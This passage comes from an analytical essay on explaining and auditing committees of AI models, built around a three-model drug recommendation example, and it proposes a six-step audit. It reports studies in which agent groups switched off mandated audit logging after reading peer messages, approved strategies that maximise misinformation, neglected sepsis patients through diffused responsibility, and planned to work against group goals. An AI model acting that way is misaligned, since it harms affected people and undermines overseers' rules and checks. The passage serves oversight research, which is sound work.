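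*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports the best recent result for finding the responsible agent. Its method estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the agent used them correctly. This helps to separate an agent that introduces an error from one that only passes it on. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer.

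Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs from five parts of the two collections. Their own had the highest average accuracy, 66.8% for the agent and 57.6% for the step. Its accuracy for the agent ranged from 58.6% to 84.0%, and other methods did slightly or clearly better on two of the five parts. All eight used the same decision model, which makes the comparison fairer, but they might rank differently with another model. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, report a different method that locates the faulty step 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more often than the best of the other methods they tested. They did not test BLADE.

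Even the best average therefore leaves about one responsible agent in three unidentified. The task also differs from explaining a committee's verdict. Guo and colleagues, following the original collection, count an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and choose the earliest if there are several. Suppose the drug is effective but unsafe, and the patient suffers harm. M1 and M3 were both wrong about safety, and the committee would have withheld the drug if either had been right, so this definition picks out whichever answered first. M2 was right about both premises, but its vote for p was also pivotal. An explanation of the verdict has to include that vote, which a search for errors would miss.

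### Reasons written by a chair model

When a committee has a chair, the chair normally gives the user an explanation along with the answer. The explanation may be clear and well argued, but it is a new output, not a record of how the other models reached their views.

The chair may be unable to give reasons that a majority supports. Suppose it follows the two members who would withhold the drug. If it says the drug is unsafe, it gives M2's reason, which M1 and M3 reject. If it says the drug is unlikely to work, it gives M3's reason, which M1 and M2 reject. If it gives both reasons, it states a combination that no member holds. An accurate account would have to report that two members oppose the drug for different reasons, each of which most of the committee rejects.

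Some designs make such an account less likely. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) describes a council based on Karpathy's program. The researchers gave the chair's answer the same format and style as a single model's, so that the evaluator would judge it without bias. In ordinary use, that format would hide any disagreement among the models. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), an analyst model writes notes on the members' answers, including their disagreements. A separate model then writes the final answer from the task and these notes, without seeing the members' answers.

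*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that chairs lose information. It tested eight models in roles that involve summarising or judging other people's work. In one test, a model acted as the chair of a UK parliamentary committee and wrote a report on the evidence from an inquiry. The researchers had edited two witnesses' claims so that each carried two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted scope. When the models cited these claims, they left out both limitations in 20% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The drug committee's chair would make a similar mistake if it reported M3's judgment that the drug is safe but left out M3's condition that the patient's kidneys are healthy.

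Another test examined how chairs weigh disagreement. The models decided whether to accept scientific papers, each with three vague reviews on one side and one specific review on the other. The vague majority always opposed the conference's actual decision. When the prompt gave only the role and task, the models followed the majority in 48% of cases. When they saw the paper without reviews, they reached the majority's decision 17 percentage points less often. Telling them to judge independently and not simply count votes reduced the 48% to 28%. Xie and colleagues point out that a chair that weighs arguments can reach the same decision as one that counts votes, so they changed the reviews to see how the decision responded.

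They did not test whether a majority of the members shared the chair's stated reasons. But their results give the doctor reason to compare a chair's explanation with the members' own answers before relying on it.

### What members report about their own part

The doctor could instead ask each model how much it contributed. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied such statements in 400 pairs of agents. All the agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and were prompted to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. In each round, each agent chose one of nine places to look for food. Places farther along offered larger rewards but more danger from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

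The agents claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures, as people did in the same task. In people, this bias was weaker among those who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing. In the agents, the corresponding correlation was only −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, which was not statistically significant, once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. The agents' claims about responsibility were therefore largely unrelated to how much weight they gave their partner's outcome.

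The statements were somewhat related to the agents' behavior, since agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. Okada and colleagues still warn against relying on self-reports alone to oversee such systems. They tested one model on one task, and the agents divided responsibility for a shared result instead of explaining a vote, so the finding may not apply to other committees.

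Even an honest report could mislead the doctor. If M2 replies, "I advised against the drug," that is true, but it leaves out M2's vote for p, and the committee would not have recommended the drug without that vote. M2 can usefully explain why it accepted p, provided that it gives the same reasons when the doctor rephrases the question. The doctor has to work out M2's part in the verdict from the votes and the committee's rule.

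### What a sufficient explanation contains

For the running example, an explanation of the verdict needs three parts:

- The rule: the committee recommends the drug if a majority accepts that it is likely to work and a majority accepts that it is safe. It does not count votes on the recommendation.
- The profile on the premises: M1 and M2 accept that the drug is likely to work, and M3 does not. M1 and M3 accept that it is safe, and M2 does not.
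- The pivotal judgments: M1's and M2's acceptance of p, and M1's and M3's acceptance of q. If any one of these had been a rejection, the committee would have withheld the drug.

A member can give this explanation without agreeing with the recommendation, and a program with a record of the votes can produce it without a language model. The explanation must include the rule because the same profile leads to the opposite verdict under a direct vote. The profile also lets the doctor work out that M2 and M3 oppose the recommendation, since all three models accept the same standard. The pivotal judgments can be derived from the rule and the profile, but listing them shows the doctor which answers are most worth checking. A doctor worried about safety, for example, would next ask M1 and M3 why they consider the drug safe, and M2 why it does not.

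If all three models accept both premises, no single judgment is pivotal, because the committee would still recommend the drug if one model changed its mind. The explanation should then give the smallest sets of judgments that would change the verdict if reversed together, such as any two members' acceptance of p. Sharma similarly searched for the smallest set of lost or delayed messages that explained a loss. The search found the right cause even when either of two faults was enough to produce the loss, while testing one fault at a time found nothing in that case.

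With a chair model, there may be no fixed rule to report. A developer can instead change M2's answer about p, keep the other members' answers the same, and run the chair many times with each version. If the chair recommends the drug in 90% of runs with M2's original answer and in 30% with the changed one, M2's judgment made a large difference, whatever reasons the chair gives.

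## What tests of members reveal about the committee

A hospital that asks M1, M2 and M3 separately whether to give the drug gets one yes and two noes. If the committee then recommends the drug, there are two possible reasons. The committee's rule may have combined the same three judgments into a yes, or the models may have judged differently in the committee, for example because they read one another's answers.

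In the running example, the premise-based rule combines the members' judgments without changing them. Discussion, by contrast, can change a member's judgment before the vote. Suppose the committee votes directly on the recommendation, but M3 first reads M1's argument that the drug is likely to work and is persuaded. M3 already thinks the drug is safe, so it votes in favor, and the recommendation passes by two votes to one.

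| | Combined judgments | Changed judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Premise-based | Direct vote on the recommendation |
| Models asked alone | M1 recommends, M2 and M3 do not | M1 recommends, M2 and M3 do not |
| Models in the committee | Same judgments as alone | M3 now accepts p and recommends |
| Committee | Recommends | Recommends |

If the rule only combines the models' judgments, the hospital can test each model on p and q, apply the rule and predict the verdict correctly. If the judgments change, the same calculation wrongly predicts that the committee will withhold the drug. The hospital's tests give the same results in both cases, so further tests of the models alone will not correct the error.

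Only combined judgments illustrate the autonomy thesis. When members change their judgments instead, the committee agrees with M1 and M3 as they now judge, so it does not overrule a majority. Most of the experiments below either found changed judgments or compared finished work without recording what each member thought of it. They are good reason for developers to test the assembled committee, but they do not prove the autonomy thesis, because members were never asked about linked premises and a conclusion.

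Some evidence concerns combination alone. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined panels of models that choose the better of two answers, and compared their outcomes with those of a reference panel of four judges balanced between model families. When one judge on a panel belonged to the same family as one of the competing systems, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the reference. Panels drawn from a single family differed in 22.1% of outcomes for Qwen models and 58.3% for Gemma models. These differences came from changing the panels' members, while each judge's own verdicts stayed the same. But each panel's verdict still followed from its judges' views of the same pair of answers, so this result does not illustrate the autonomy thesis either.

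### Twelve tasks for organisations and single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to groups of agents. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In the groups, which the researchers call AI organisations, agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, where five of the eight researchers worked.

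In ten tasks, a consultancy prepares a proposal for a client. Its managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communications director writes the proposal. Each scenario draws on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a regional bank wants more customers and higher profits, goals that regulators said Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending.

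The other two tasks were to write software. A news recommender had to pick 50 articles that would attract many views, from a collection that included misinformation. The researchers assigned the view counts, giving misinformation higher counts on average. A treatment program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In the organisation, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's contributions.

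The single agent ran on the same model and had the whole task. For the consultancy, it received a list of the organisation's roles and was told to simulate the members' discussion before writing. For the software, it could run more iterations than an individual coder because it had more to do.

Language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the grades to a range from 0 to 1. The business grade covered six criteria, including innovation and cost savings. The researchers adapted the eight criteria for the ethics grade, including dignity and non-discrimination, from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The ethics grade therefore measures whether a proposal follows the developer's own standard, not whether it is ethical in every sense. The researchers didn't need a model to grade the software, because they could run it on new data and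 count views, misinformation, costs and missed sepsis cases.

On average, organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the 7-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, because single agents more often declined to write the proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. For example, proposals to expand a social media company averaged 6.53 from single agents and 3.41 from organisations.

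A language model grader might reward cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals by what each would do if carried out, without knowing which kind of system had written it. On the scale from 0 to 1, they gave organisations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the model grader. The gap was in the same direction but somewhat smaller. The human ratings correlated only moderately with the grader's (0.566), and the raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics.

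### How the organisations lost sight of ethics

In the transcripts, Shen and colleagues found two mechanisms that could explain the gap. One was the division of the task. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed without considering them. A single agent working on the whole problem always discussed ethics explicitly.

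The software showed a similar pattern. The single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the organisation used a language model without such safeguards in 37 of 50.

The other mechanism was a failure of coordination. In the consultancy, agents that were focused on their own subtasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. Agents that refused to take part also dropped out of the exchange, so the final proposal contained only the work of those that continued. The coders' approval was often superficial. In one run, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second coder, which had itself written a more balanced program, approved it without comment.

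Some of these mechanisms can work without changing any agent's judgment. An agent that objects and then receives no more emails may keep its view, but its objection has no effect on the proposal, much as M2's safety objection has no effect under the premise-based rule. An agent that only searches the web may never form a view on the proposal. The coder that approved the misinformation strategy may have changed its judgment or merely deferred. The experiment compared finished work, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from each cause.

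The gap did not depend strongly on how the researchers arranged the organisation. They sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents each and varied the hierarchy, the roles and who could email whom. The agents' instructions mattered more. Giving a larger share of agents benign prompts, rather than prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics, raised the ethics score and lowered the business score.

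### Models for which the gap shrinks or disappears

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. A smaller gap could mean that its organisations had become more like its single agents. But a generally more cautious model could also raise both scores and leave the gap as it was. To separate these possibilities, the researchers fitted the equation

score = β₁·(organisation) + β₂·(Opus 4.5) + β₃·(organisation × Opus 4.5),

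with a further adjustment for the scenario in the consultancy tasks. Each term in brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. β₁ is then the gap for Opus 4.1, β₂ is the change that the newer model brings for single agents, and β₁ + β₃ is the gap for Opus 4.5. On the ethics score, from 0 to 1, the results were as follows.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Change for single agents | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
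|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | +0.213 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly closed for the consultancy and the sepsis task, and the organisations' business advantage nearly disappeared with it. For the recommender, single agents and organisations became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

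The results for other models were also mixed. The gaps between single agents and organisations were about as large for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations. OpenAI did not train it on Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers also graded it by six criteria from OpenAI's published specification. By those criteria, single agents and organisations differed in only some scenarios, such as the bank's, where the difference was 1.4 points. Organisations of GPT-5-mini were much less effective than single agents because the model often failed to follow instructions, such as the format for emails. Organisations of aligned agents therefore do not always behave worse than single agents, and some comparisons partly measure whether a model can work in a team.

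In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether better models will solve the problem, as the Opus 4.5 results might suggest. They used the two software tasks and five Anthropic models, though not Opus 4.5. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who could not message one another. In the sepsis task, the teams had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each system had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which meant that a program within the budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis.

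When Mythos Preview worked in teams, the share of sepsis cases its programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower, on average, than when it worked alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on the recommender. Its share of misinformation there was only 3 points higher in teams than alone, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A developer who used the gap on one task to predict the gap on the other would have been badly wrong.

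Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent a harm because others could also act. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on safety. Once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 0.039 and was no longer statistically significant.

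This analysis is suggestive, but the researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the result. The behaviours also explained less of the recommender gap, and did so consistently only for Opus 4.7. The comparison treats the single agent's choice as the standard, although no program could meet both goals. That standard seems reasonable when the alternative is to leave many fatal cases untreated, but it would need a separate defence in tasks where the safer choice is less clear.

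### How other agents' messages change a decision

A more direct test keeps the deciding model and its instructions the same and changes only what it has read. Chidichimo (2026) ran such a test in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, using agents that exchanged maintenance reports before setting up software. A rule required them to leave on audit logging, which records what the software does. The agents switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In a second task, about approving requests, they broke the rule in none of 1,800 decisions.

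Chidichimo then removed messages from the conversations and asked the agents to decide again. If h(S) measures the model's support for an action when it sees only the messages in S, and M contains all the messages, then the necessity of message i is

h(M) − h(M without i),

and its sufficiency is h({i}) − h(∅), the support it adds when it is the only message. A search over combinations of messages then found small groups to remove.

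The method was applied to 485 violations in which the messages had contributed enough support. When the agents decided again, they broke the rule in 98% of cases with all the messages and in 9% without the selected ones. Since only the messages had changed, this drop is strong evidence that the conversation affected the decisions. In 74% of these violations, the explanation directly included a message from another agent.

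Each message could be harmless on its own. In 61% of the violations, several messages each gave enough support, so removing any one made little difference. In these conversations, the violation rate was still 93% after the single most necessary message was removed. A reviewer who checks one message or one agent at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. However, the method does not show which decisions are wrong. In recorded games where players vote to expel a hidden impostor, removing the selected information also disrupted many correct votes.

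Discussion can change moral judgments too. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on dilemmas in which directly harming one person would benefit others. All six judged the harmful act more acceptable after discussing it in pairs or groups of three than when reasoning alone. Groups of people shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. People become more sensitive to the outcome, while the models became either less sensitive to the moral rule or more impartial between strangers and people they know.

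### When a majority keeps itself in place

If agents tend to follow the majority, a group can keep an opinion that its members would not choose if they started evenly split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In the main experiments, each group had 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it the others' current opinions and asked which opinion in the pair it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

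Let m be the number of agents that support the first opinion minus the number that support the second, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their bias towards one of the opinions. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the others and with an outside field.

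In a large group, the average opinion settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1, a majority can persist against the agents' bias as long as the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For example, if β is 2, the threshold is about 0.27. With a bias of 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. Yet if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, the group can remain there, with about 94% supporting it. With a bias of 0.3, the same group would return to the first opinion.

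De Marzo and colleagues found this pattern in the simulations. Groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, almost all groups stayed with it. Groups of the same model always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting point. On the gender question, groups of Llama 3.1 8B did not sustain a majority against the model's bias. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the threshold for Gemma 3 27B, 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

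Temporary members could have a lasting effect. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, and the original 50 kept that opinion after the 35 left. An auditor who tested only the 50 remaining agents would find the same model and instructions as before, but the group would now hold the opposite position. On energy, even 225 agents that always supported one position had no lasting effect.

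The researchers estimated the bias h from agents that could see the others' opinions, so h does not measure what a model says when asked alone, and a "misaligned" group is one that departs from the opinion it would move toward from an even split. An agent that switches whenever the majority does may also have no settled judgment on the question. The result still matters for an audit, because a single test in which the agent sees no majority would miss its dependence on the majority.

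### From two agents to ten thousand

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured what each model preferred before any interaction. They used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they do not. Each agent remembers its recent rounds. The agents are not told to make the whole group agree, but in most cases the group eventually does.

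The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words, with 1,000 runs for groups of 24. Some groups amplified the model's initial preference. Others settled mostly on one word even though the model had started with no preference. Still others settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. Llama agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

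Similar individual preferences could also lead to opposite results. The four models were nearly identical in how often they first chose "her" or "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". The difference must therefore have come from how the agents responded to the rounds they remembered, which testing an agent with an empty memory cannot reveal.

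The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Flint and colleagues simulated the agents using each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, rather than running thousands of language models at once. They first checked that the simulation closely matched direct runs.

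These results show that a developer cannot assume that a group of 24 will behave like a group of three. They are weaker evidence about whether judgments change, because an agent that picks a word to match its partner is not claiming that anything is true. M3 might likewise write "yes" to reach agreement with the other models, yet still deny that the drug works when it has no reason to match them.

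### Judges that see earlier ratings

Many committees include models that rate or review other models' work. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier rating affects a later one. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, the researchers also told them that the text was a revision and gave them the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose that score at random from values below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it contained no information about the text.

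Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average when they saw this information. The drop was 0.706 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.411 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The texts were the same in both conditions, so only the judges' assessments changed. The comparison does not separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the other details. All the earlier scores were low, so it also does not show whether high scores would raise ratings as much.

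The effect extended beyond numerical scores. On a company's human-labelled data, an earlier wrong label shifted 10.18% of correct judgments towards that error. A warning to disregard the earlier information did not reduce the overall effect on scores, but it somewhat improved accuracy on the company's data.

Judges may see peers' answers instead of peers' ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated the effect of peers' responses on the answer from their effect on the judge. A model answered a question, read six responses that the researchers had written for supposed peers, and answered again. Judges then rated this second answer, once without the peers' responses and once with them.

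Wrong peers had a large effect on the answers, larger than that of correct peers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular false claim. The average was 14.2% with no peers, 9.0% when all six peers were correct and 32.6% when all six were wrong.

Seeing peer answers also changed how judges rated an identical answer, but the direction varied by model. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the visible peers were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings barely changed. Guerra and colleagues also found that judges often failed to recognise correct answers, giving them one of the two highest ratings only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the judges were shown the right answer.

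An apparent difference between members and a committee can therefore come partly from the grader. If a hospital's grader reads M3's answer alone in one test and the whole discussion in another, the scores may differ even if M3's answer is the same. This explanation is less likely for the consultancy experiment, because the graders rated finished proposals and human raters found the same gap.

### Cases in which members do predict the group

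Tests of a single model have some use. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, compared a group's majority view after discussion with the same model's direct answer. The groups discussed 710 ethical disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news topics, each with a yes-or-no question. Each group ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. Each agent received only some of the facts and an assigned starting position, and the agents then exchanged views for three rounds.

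In most settings, the group's majority matched the direct answer in about 65% to 76% of cases. The lowest rate was 58.7%, for Gemini groups discussing news topics when every agent could read all the others. The majority therefore often followed the model's own tendency, even though the researchers had given the agents different facts and positions. But on yes-or-no questions, two unrelated sources that each answer yes half the time would agree in half of cases. A match rate of 70% is useful for predicting the average result, but the direct answer would still fail to predict the majority in three cases out of ten.

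A match also does not mean that the group reasoned well. By the last round, groups had lost between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered most to the question. Interaction made this worse. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of these facts in full discussion, compared with 19.2% over three rounds without communicating.

In a separate test, Wan and colleagues chose moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. Groups reached the wrong verdict in about a fifth of them. This is evidence that a member's success does not guarantee the group's. We can't infer from it that groups are less accurate overall, because the test left out the cases that the single model got wrong and a group might have corrected.

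Discussion can also make members' own answers match the group's. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues formed mixed groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked each model for a private rating after its group had agreed on one. The private ratings exactly matched the group's for 82 of 100 scientific papers. When the models looked for sabotage in records of another agent's work, 417 of 447 private ratings matched exactly. The models were not told to repeat the group's rating and were free to return to their first answer or give a new one.

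In one task, the models did more than copy the group. When they estimated the number of small disks in a jar, their private estimates after discussion were at least as accurate as the group's for all 14 photographs. In the other two tasks with private ratings, the models matched the group's accuracy but did not improve on it. The discussions had also made these groups more accurate, so changes in judgment can improve a committee, and auditors who treated every change as a fault would penalise useful corrections.

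A model asked after the discussion usually gave the group's answer, but its prompt still contained the whole conversation. If the hospital asks M3 about the drug in a new session, M3 has no record of what M1 argued and may well give its original answer. The hospital would then find a disagreement that did not exist when the committee made its recommendation.

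## How to audit a committee as a whole

The committee's rule determines how much an audit of its members can certify about the committee. Suppose an auditor has tested M1, M2 and M3 separately and found that each recommends the drug exactly when it judges the drug both safe and likely to work. Suppose also that the models judge the same way in the committee as alone. The following table shows which of three desirable properties then hold under each rule.

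| Property | Premise-based rule | Direct vote on the recommendation | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No member recommends a drug it judges unsafe | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The committee recommends only drugs that most members judge safe | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The committee never recommends a drug that most members would refuse | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The first property concerns only the members, so it holds under every rule. The member audit establishes it without information about how the committee votes.

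The second property holds under the premise-based rule because the committee cannot recommend the drug unless a majority accepts q. The rule does not count the members' own recommendations. Under a direct vote, the second property depends on the first. Suppose M1 accepts both premises and votes for the drug, M2 judges it unsafe but votes for it, and M3 judges it unsafe and votes against it. The committee recommends the drug by two votes to one, although only M1 thinks it is safe. Under the veto rule, one such mistake cannot violate the second property in a committee of three, because the other two members must also vote for the drug, and they do so only if they judge it safe.

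The third property holds under a direct vote, because most members have voted for any drug the committee recommends, and under the veto rule, because all of them have. It fails under the premise-based rule, as the running example shows, even though all three models passed when tested separately.

Real audits find members with low error rates rather than perfect ones. If each member recommends a drug it judges unsafe in at most 1% of cases, a committee of three that votes directly can violate the second property in at most 3% of cases, because each violation requires at least one member to make this mistake. Members' error rates don't similarly limit how often the third property fails under the premise-based rule. In the earlier example, that rule overruled the majority in 13% of cases even though every member was perfectly consistent.

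None of this applies if the models judge differently in the committee than they do alone. Shen and colleagues' AI organisations scored worse on ethics than single agents running on the same model, so an auditor also has to test the assembled system.

### An audit in six steps

An end-to-end audit tests the committee with its rule, prompts and communication in place. The costs below are for the three models and 300 patients, a sample size explained later.

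| Step | What it detects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the version of every part | Changes to the committee during the audit | Storage, and keeping old versions available |
| 2. List the connected propositions | Questions on which the committee could contradict itself or overrule its members | A medical expert's time |
| 3. Record each member's judgments, alone and in session | Unstable judgments, and judgments that change in the committee | 8,100 model calls alone and 2,700 in session |
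| 4. Record the rule and the chair model's input | Lost information and undocumented tie-breaks | Storage, and access to the program |
| 5. Compare the verdicts | Divergence and its source | Very little once the records exist |
| 6. Replace or rerun one member at a time | Which members a verdict depends on | 900 more committee runs to replace each member once |

The auditor first holds constant everything that can affect the output: the models, prompts, rule, chair, order of questions, stored decisions and random settings. A company can change the model behind a name, so the auditor should repeat some of the first cases at the end. If the answers have shifted by more than their usual random variation, some part of the committee has probably changed.

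The list of propositions in the second step should include every premise the members rely on. The auditor can check the list by comparing each member's recommendation with its answers on the premises. If M1 rates the drug as safe and likely to work but still recommends against it, either M1 is inconsistent or the list is missing a premise, such as whether a better treatment exists. An expert then has to find out which.

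In the third step, the auditor first asks each member each question in a new session, several times and in different words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how reliable a single answer is when a model responds to harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and a majority of three runs matched it on 95%. If the same error rates applied independently to each member of the drug committee, then whenever the members really split two to one on the recommendation, the auditor would record the wrong majority about 13% of the time with one run per member and about 9% with three. Some of these errors would look like divergence. The figure of 8,100 calls comes from asking three models three questions three times each, which takes 27 calls per patient.

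The auditor then asks the same questions during the committee's discussion. An extra question could influence the rest of the discussion, so it is safer to copy the conversation at that point and ask in the copy. It also helps to record each member's view before it reads the others' answers. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which part of their own system had caused a failure. When they voted independently, they usually named the right part. After reading a summary of their peers' suspicions, many kept the right answer but added a part that was not faulty. On one system, this happened in 82% of votes by GPT-OSS 120B and 36% of votes by DeepSeek. Each vote still contained the agent's original judgment, so the effect of conformity appeared only in the total.

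An agent's stated answer in session may also differ from what its internal activity indicates. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. It uses this activity to estimate a "latent vote" for each agent. In the first round of debate, voting by stated answers was at least as accurate as voting by latent votes in every model. In later rounds, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers fell to 0.30 and 0.44, while that of its latent votes stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Most agents that abandoned a correct answer switched to one that no peer had given, so conformity did not explain the fall. An auditor therefore should not assume that either record is the member's real view. Estimating latent votes also requires access to the model's internal activity, which many auditors lack.

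If the committee can act, for example by ordering tests, the record should include its actions as well as its messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes planned in their messages to work against the group's goal but then chose actions that did not.

The fourth step matters most when the committee's decision rule is partly a prompt. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one model judges whether all the agents have given the same answer. If they have not, a second model reads the whole debate and chooses the answer it considers most likely. An auditor needs the first model's decision and everything the second model read, because the agents' final answers alone would not explain the result.

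Even a simple vote can depend on hidden details, such as how ties are broken. *Transect* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that keeps every model's individual judgment, labelled by model and repetition, and settles remaining ties by the order in which the models are listed. If the drug committee used this method and M3 failed to answer, whichever of M1 and M2 was listed first would decide a split between them. The record should also show whether members' reservations reach the chair. Wan and colleagues suggest tracking caveats explicitly and keeping a shared list of evidence, because agents in their experiments reached agreement while losing important facts.

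For the fifth step, the auditor compares the committee's verdict with three others:

- The verdict of most members when asked alone. This comparison gives the divergence rate.
- The verdict that the documented rule gives when applied to the members' judgments in session. A difference means that the program or the chair does not follow the rule.
- The verdict that the rule gives when applied to the members' judgments alone. If this differs from the verdict calculated from their judgments in session, the discussion changed the outcome.

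The second and third comparisons help explain the first. In the running example, both calculated verdicts match the committee's, so the divergence comes from the rule. In the earlier case where M1 persuaded M3 before a direct vote, the judgments members made in session predict the recommendation but those they made alone do not, so the divergence comes from the discussion.

In the last step, the auditor reruns one member or substitutes another model for it, then lets the rest of the committee continue. Rerunning the member shows how much the outcome depended on chance. If the member gives the same judgment every time, a substitution can still show that this judgment decided the outcome. Changing one member at a time can miss cases in which any of several members would have been enough to produce the outcome, as Chidichimo found with messages. The auditor can then change two members at once,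 which adds 3 combinations for a committee of three but 36 for a committee of nine. To limit the number of runs, the auditor can apply this step only to the divergent cases and a random sample of the others. Dividing credit among the members by Shapley values requires similar comparisons.

### Estimating the divergence rate

To estimate the rate, the auditor draws a random sample of the cases the committee will face and divides the number of divergent cases by the sample size. If the committee diverges for 39 of 300 patients, the estimate is 13%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 9.2% to 16.8%.

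Finding no divergence does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is π, the probability of seeing no divergence in n independent cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

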